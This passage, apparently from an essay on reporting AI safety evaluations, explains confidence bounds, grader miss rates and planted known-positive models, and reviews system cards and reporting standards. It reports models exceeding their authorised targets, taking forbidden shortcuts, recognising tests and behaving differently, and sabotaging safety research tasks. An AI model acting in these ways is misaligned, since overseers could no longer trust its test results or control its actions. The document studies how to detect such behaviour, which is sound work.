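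The effect of stating an error rate also depends on what readers already believe. In 2020 Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady gave 897 people written testimony about either fingerprints or a new method of comparing voices. Stating an error rate reduced guilty votes for fingerprints but not for voice comparison, which people already doubted. An error rate may therefore matter most when readers assume that a test hardly ever fails, as many will when they see a result of zero. These were online studies without the arguments of a real trial or jury deliberation, so the size of the effect could differ in court.

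### The statement for the running example

A developer could describe its 600 clean runs like this:

> Our model stayed within its permissions in extensive testing. A highly accurate automated grader found no violations, and we consider the risk of a violation very low.

Every phrase in it leaves something out. A fuller version needs a few more details, so suppose that the model came across the shortcut in every run, that its output expressed suspicion of a test in 240 of them, and that the developer had set a threshold of 2% in advance.

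> We tested whether the model would use files or accounts that it had no authority to use. We wrote 60 office tasks, each with a forbidden shortcut, and ran each one 10 times. All 600 runs finished, and the logs show that the model came across the shortcut in every run. Our automated grader, which reads the logs, flagged none of them. The model could still be taking the shortcut in up to 1.8% of runs like these, or 18 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, either the clean runs or the grader's own test score would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. This limit allows for the grader's mistakes, since it caught only 45 of 50 known violations. It also assumes that runs of the same task are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2). If they always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 6%. We gave the same test to 20 models that we had trained to take such shortcuts, which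 they did in about 5% of runs. The test missed 3 of them, but with so few models, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. It also wrongly flagged 1 of 20 models without that training. We estimate that the test would miss at least 8 in 10 models that take the shortcut only once in 1,000 runs. All the tasks were short, simulated and in English, and in 240 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. We do not know how it behaves in longer tasks, in work with other AI agents, or when it does not suspect a test. Before testing, we decided to claim a rate below 2% only if the upper limit was below 2%. We would have dropped the claim after one confirmed violation, which would have raised the limit to about 2.8%, or if the grader had caught fewer than 42 of the 50 known violations.

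The long version replaces the short version's claim about how the model behaved with what the developer observed, which is that the grader flagged nothing. It also replaces "extensive" with 60 tasks and 600 runs. Readers need both numbers because 600 different tasks would be stronger evidence. "Highly accurate" becomes 45 out of 50, so readers can see that the grader misses some violations and how little data its score is based on.

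The statement now replaces "very low" with a limit of 1.8% and gives it next to the 2% that the developer had decided to rule out. The comparison gives readers the context that people in the trust experiments lacked, and shows that the result only just met the standard. If the developer knows how often the shortcut comes up in ordinary work, it can add a count. For example, if 1% of a million tasks offer a shortcut, the limit corresponds to about 180 violations.

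The short version does not mention the planted models, so its readers have no evidence that the test would catch a model that misbehaves. The long version gives the miss rate as a share of the 20 planted models and how often those models took the shortcut. It leaves out the chance that the new model has the behaviour, because that depends on the base rate. The developer can add the table of 1,000 models for readers who want to know that chance.

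The paragraph on conditions is more useful than a general warning that "no test is perfect" because a customer who plans to run the model for days at a time can see from it that the test didn't cover such use. The last paragraph shows that the developer could have failed its own test. Without it, a reader can't tell whether one violation, or five, would have led to the same reassuring conclusion.

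Many people will read only the summary at the front of a system card, so the developer also needs a sentence that is short without being stronger than the full statement:

> Our grader flagged no forbidden shortcuts in 600 runs, but the true rate in such tasks could be as high as 1.8%. The test also missed 3 of 20 models that we had trained to take these shortcuts.

Before publication, the developer can check its wording by showing the draft to a few people who had no part in the test. It could ask them what the highest violation rate consistent with the results is, and whether "3 of 20" is the chance that the new model misbehaves. If several answer yes to the second question, the sentence needs rewriting.

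## Checking a published report

Most people who rely on a negative finding did not run the tests and cannot repeat them. A regulator or customer may have only the developer's report. The seven questions below help such a reader decide how far to trust its conclusion. Their order matters because a precise error rate is of little use if the claim is unclear.

| Question | What the report should give |
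|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The model version, the capability or behaviour, and the conditions the claim covers |
| What counted? | The definition of a success or violation, and a count of every outcome, including refusals and crashes |
| What is the bound? | The number of runs and of distinct tasks, and the highest rate or score still compatible with the results |
| How often is the grader wrong? | Its misses and its false alarms, as separate figures |
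| Did the test catch known positives? | How many the evaluators tried, how many the test missed, and how they obtained them |
| How hard did the evaluators try? | Prompts, tools, hours of work, and signs that the model recognised a test |
| What would have falsified the claim? | A result, fixed before the test, that would have changed the conclusion |

### Reading the claim and the numbers

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." The sentence describes what Anthropic's cyber tests found, and it would be just as true if the tests were too weak to find anything. The card also places Opus 5.5 below Anthropic's CB-2 weapons threshold, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. This argument is sensible, but a mistake about Mythos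 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5, so the two findings are not independent.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities. That rating also includes a negative finding, that neither model is known to have reached Critical, the next level up. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology evaluations for the two levels, which helps readers match each test to the judgement it supports.

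A reader should also check which version of the model a report covers. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but states that its observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model. In such a case, the reader should check whether the developer kept training the model afterwards or changed its safeguards.

A reported rate also depends on the rule for what counts as a case. The 43% that Anthropic reported for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 covers only audit transcripts that the judge model scored 6 or more out of 10, as cheema explains. Transcripts scored from 2 to 5 can include some in which Mythos 5.2 was aware of the test but did not act on it, so the share with any awareness could be much higher than 43%.

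The next thing to look for is the number of runs. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra states that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no run count beside the two figures. The 95% upper confidence bound on Astra's rate would be 14% if there were 20 independent runs and 0.15% if there were 2,000. Because the 0% is reported without a decimal place, it could also be 0.4% rounded down.

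Comparing Astra with Sol takes much less data. A model that misbehaved 48% of the time would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of completing 20 independent runs without misbehaving. So a reader can accept that Astra did far better than Sol on this test without accepting that Astra's rate is close to zero.

When a report compares two models, an interval for the difference is more useful than an interval for each. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, suggests that readers check whether the two intervals overlap. This works for its example of 83 and 87 correct answers out of 100, but it can mislead. The intervals for 83 and 93 out of 100 also overlap, although two equally accurate models would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time.

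Some evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. METR (2026) said this of the 38 tasks, among its hardest software tasks, that it ran on Claude Mythos 5 in June. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. METR reported this judgement separately from the test result, so readers can see that it doesn't rest on the 38 tasks alone.

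An outside evaluator's agreement adds less when much of the evidence came from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. Those tests are an independent check, but any weakness in Anthropic's elicitation would also affect the benchmark scores.

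A low rate of misbehaviour can also result from training on situations like the test. If a developer writes a test after an incident and then trains the next model on similar scenarios, a low rate on that test shows that the training worked for such scenarios, but not how far it generalises. OpenAI says the alignment section of its Astra card explains how the tests relate to training. Readers of other cards should look for a similar explanation.

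### Working backwards from a missing number

A report that omits an error rate may still be useful, because the reader can calculate how low that rate would have to be for the conclusion to hold.

Suppose the developer in the running example had claimed a violation rate below 2% but said nothing about its grader. The 600 clean runs put the upper bound on flagged violations at 1.39%. Dividing this by 2% gives 0.70, so the claim holds only if the grader catches at least 70% of violations. On average, the graders in Ghafouri's clinical study caught at least 70% of most kinds of planted error, but a smaller share of misreported values. The claim is therefore plausible for obvious violations and doubtful for subtle ones.

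A report may instead omit the number of distinct tasks. At a correlation of 0.2, 600 runs spread over 60 tasks give the 1.4% bound. If the developer had used only 20 tasks and run each 30 times, the bound would be 3.3%, and the results would not support the claim even if the grader made no errors.

A reader can treat the test's miss rate in the same way. Let *r* be the highest chance the reader will accept that a passing model has the property. With base rate *b* and specificity *c*, the largest tolerable miss rate is

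*c* × [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *b*)/*b*].

The table uses a specificity of 95% and accepts a 5% chance that a passing model misbehaves.

| Base rate | Largest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% |

This reader could accept a test that misses nearly half of all misbehaving models if misbehaviour were uncommon. But if half of comparable models misbehaved, even the 15% miss rate measured on the planted models would be three times what the reader could accept. The calculation doesn't replace a measured rate, but it shows which missing numbers could overturn the conclusion.

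### What reviewers have found in earlier reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. A reviewer marks each applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

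| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Results that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; agreement between human graders, or a comparison of the automatic grader with people or other graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompts and tools |
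| Model performance | 3 | Measures of uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | Results that would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance; time allowed to interpret the results; disagreements about them |

These criteria cover most of the seven questions, but not how often the test misses a model known to have the capability. Comparing an automatic grader with people reveals only mistakes in grading, not whether the questions or the elicitation were good enough. A developer could satisfy every applicable criterion with a test whose miss rate nobody had measured. McCaslin and colleagues make clear that the standard is about the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests.

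In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring or early summer 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, then all three resolved any disagreements together. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

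In one count, 16 of the 23 criteria were fully or partially satisfied by at least one of the three reports, but no report came close to 16 for any single test. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, or stated concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusion.

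All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the human experts' scores, which the other two provided. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini's six biology and chemistry results, the model scored higher than the experts on three and was possibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Without expert scores, readers of the Gemini report could see how precise the model's scores were but had no way to tell whether they indicated a dangerous level of ability.

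The o3 report shows how a scoring rule can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's creators at SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity organisation, later used their recommended version, which requires a model to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

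Anthropic published no sample question from one of its tests, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. They could still calculate from the number of questions that the 95% interval around a score near 50% would extend about 17 percentage points either way.

A much larger survey suggests that missing details are normal in AI testing generally. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same thing, the outside evaluators had provided 16.6% of those settings and the developers none.

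In the survey, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance or to different settings, but an ordinary confidence interval would not cover the effect of settings. The survey draws on public databases, so it may count a detail as missing when the developer published it elsewhere. It also covers all kinds of benchmarks, not just safety tests.

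Reviewers have found that reports play down some results as well as omitting others. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula points out that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's card includes this finding, but under a reassuring headline. Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with telling readers more than its competitors do about how models compare.

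When a report gives a ratio, such as a sevenfold increase, readers should look for the two rates behind it. The rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

### The questions applied to recent system cards

The table applies three of the questions to one card from each company. The Anthropic and OpenAI cards date from September 2026, and both companies published newer ones in November. Google's is from June 2025, so it is weak evidence of the company's current practice.

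| Card | Intervals shown | Grader error given | Miss rate given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | For some biology scores and a general capability index | In words, for the DNA design test | None for the CB-2 finding |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | For some jailbreak tests | Partly, through tests of how well monitors detect misbehaviour | None for the honeypot test, but an older model serves as one known positive |
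| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | For the virology test | Not needed for multiple-choice answers | None for the biology and chemistry findings |

Intervals are the easiest of the three to provide because a developer can calculate them from results it already has. They appear mostly beside individual scores, but the most important conclusions, such as Anthropic's on CB-2, depend on judgement.

A single known positive, such as Sol, can't provide a useful miss rate, but checking that the test detects it takes little effort and rules out a test that never detects anything.

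Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 is weakest on the last of the seven questions. Mowshowitz quotes its results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

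These are estimates and opinions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model. The groups were also small. The 95% interval for a result of 13 out of 16 is 54% to 96%. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic could address part of that concern by choosing in advance a feasibility score that would change its conclusion, perhaps 5 out of 10.

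He disagrees with Anthropic about its threshold for AI research, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. He says METR estimated a speed-up at Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, so the upper limit is well above the threshold.

### What standards and laws ask for

Several organisations have published guidance on reporting AI tests, and some governments have made rules about it. None of the documents in the table requires a developer to state a miss rate.

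| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | Uncertainty, number of runs, checks on graders, conditions that would falsify the conclusion |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary; public draft of January 2026 | Good practice in choosing, running, analysing and reporting automated benchmarks |
| International measurement network's best practice | Voluntary; July 2026 | Measures of uncertainty, checks of automatic graders against people, reports of evaluation awareness |
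| AEF-1 | Voluntary, for outside evaluators | Adequate access, disclosure of funding, control over methods and analysis |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, Appendix 3 | For companies that sign the Code | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility |
| California's frontier AI transparency law | Binding | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the AI 800-2 draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The international network's document still linked to that draft in July, so anyone who cites AI 800-2 should check whether a final version has replaced it.

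The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends checking an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This works well for common outcomes, but evaluators also need to add known cases of rare violations to the sample to check how well the grader detects them.

The network's document also says that evaluators should develop their prompts on tasks separate from those used for the final score. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out agent tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, so most misbehaviour tests fall outside its scope.

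A footnote in the same document summarises the relevant part of the EU Code. Internal validity means that a result is correct for the conditions of the test, and external validity means that it carries over to other conditions, such as real use. A grader that misses violations undermines internal validity, while a model that behaves better when it recognises a test undermines external validity. A measured miss rate on known positives would be good evidence of both, but the network's description of the requirement doesn't mention it.

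AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it follows the standard by asking for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, disclosing any funding, and never accepting payment that depends on its results. It also states publicly if its access was too limited to support a conclusion. These rules make it harder for a developer to influence a negative finding, but an independent evaluator can still use an insensitive test.

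As enacted in September 2025, California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could probably comply by reporting that it found zero failures without reporting how often its tests miss them, as long as it did not claim more than the tests could support.

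### Objections to publishing more

Some details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker if published. Others could end up in the training data of later models, which would then have seen the questions in advance. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for biology tests.

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
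| The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations including statistical power |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Detailed threat models, methods and interpretation, and how evaluators enhanced the model |
| Only those who need it to protect the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

Most of what a reader needs to judge a miss rate could go in the public tier. An attacker can't learn how to make a weapon from the fact that a test missed 3 of 20 planted models. A breakdown by type of violation is more sensitive, because an attacker could choose the type that the grader usually misses. The developer could publish the overall rate, say that the rate varies by type, and share the breakdown only with a government institute until the developer has improved the grader.

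The forum reports that many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model during elicitation, but there was no consensus, so those details went into the middle tier. It suggests that developers could still tell the public roughly how many hours they spent on elicitation, which would help readers distinguish a brief attempt from a serious one.

Some experts also told the forum that reports should be more open when they claim a capability is absent, partly because there should be less dangerous information to reveal. But this holds only if the negative finding is correct. If the test missed the capability, detailed transcripts could contain the information the developer meant to withhold. Outside scrutiny is most valuable in that case, so an independent expert should see the transcripts before the developer decides what to publish.

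McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for details too sensitive to print. An independent body, such as a government safety institute, would see the full information, and the developer would include that body's statement in the report. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable results. It also says whether any redactions affect its conclusions. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest to check for leaks.

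A bare "85% sensitivity" suggests more precision than the evidence can support, but that is no reason to leave out "17 of 20, with a miss rate between 3% and 38%", whose wide range makes the uncertainty clear. ISED proposes intervals for almost all evaluations, and the developer should say beside each one what it does not cover. When no defensible number exists, METR's plain statement that its tasks could not bound Mythos 5's capabilities is better than an invented figure.

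Developers may also fear that rivals, journalists or lawyers will use a published miss rate against them. This fear has some support from forensic science, where the *Shipp* court limited a firearms examiner's testimony because of a published error rate. Competitors who publish no rate can look safer by comparison. A shared table format would reduce that advantage, because readers would see that the competitor had left the miss rate blank.

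Hiding a weakness can also harm a developer. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A developer that discloses a weakness before anyone is harmed has at least warned its customers. It is still uncertain how courts would treat a published miss rate for an AI test, and I would not assume that disclosure always benefits the developer. This is a reason for regulators to require a miss rate from every developer instead of relying on volunteers.

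Finally, evaluators often have little time. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Even so, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a useful finding: with the system's biology filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request in the test.

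Much of what reports leave out takes little or no testing time. A developer can calculate an upper bound in minutes, and before the model is ready it can decide what would falsify its claim. Measuring a miss rate takes longer, because someone has to train or collect the known positives. But the developer can do most of that work between releases using older models, then check a few positives made from the new one. If it can't do that before launch, it can make a weaker claim on release day and publish the miss rate later. SecureBio published its own account of the Astra tests 15 days after the launch.
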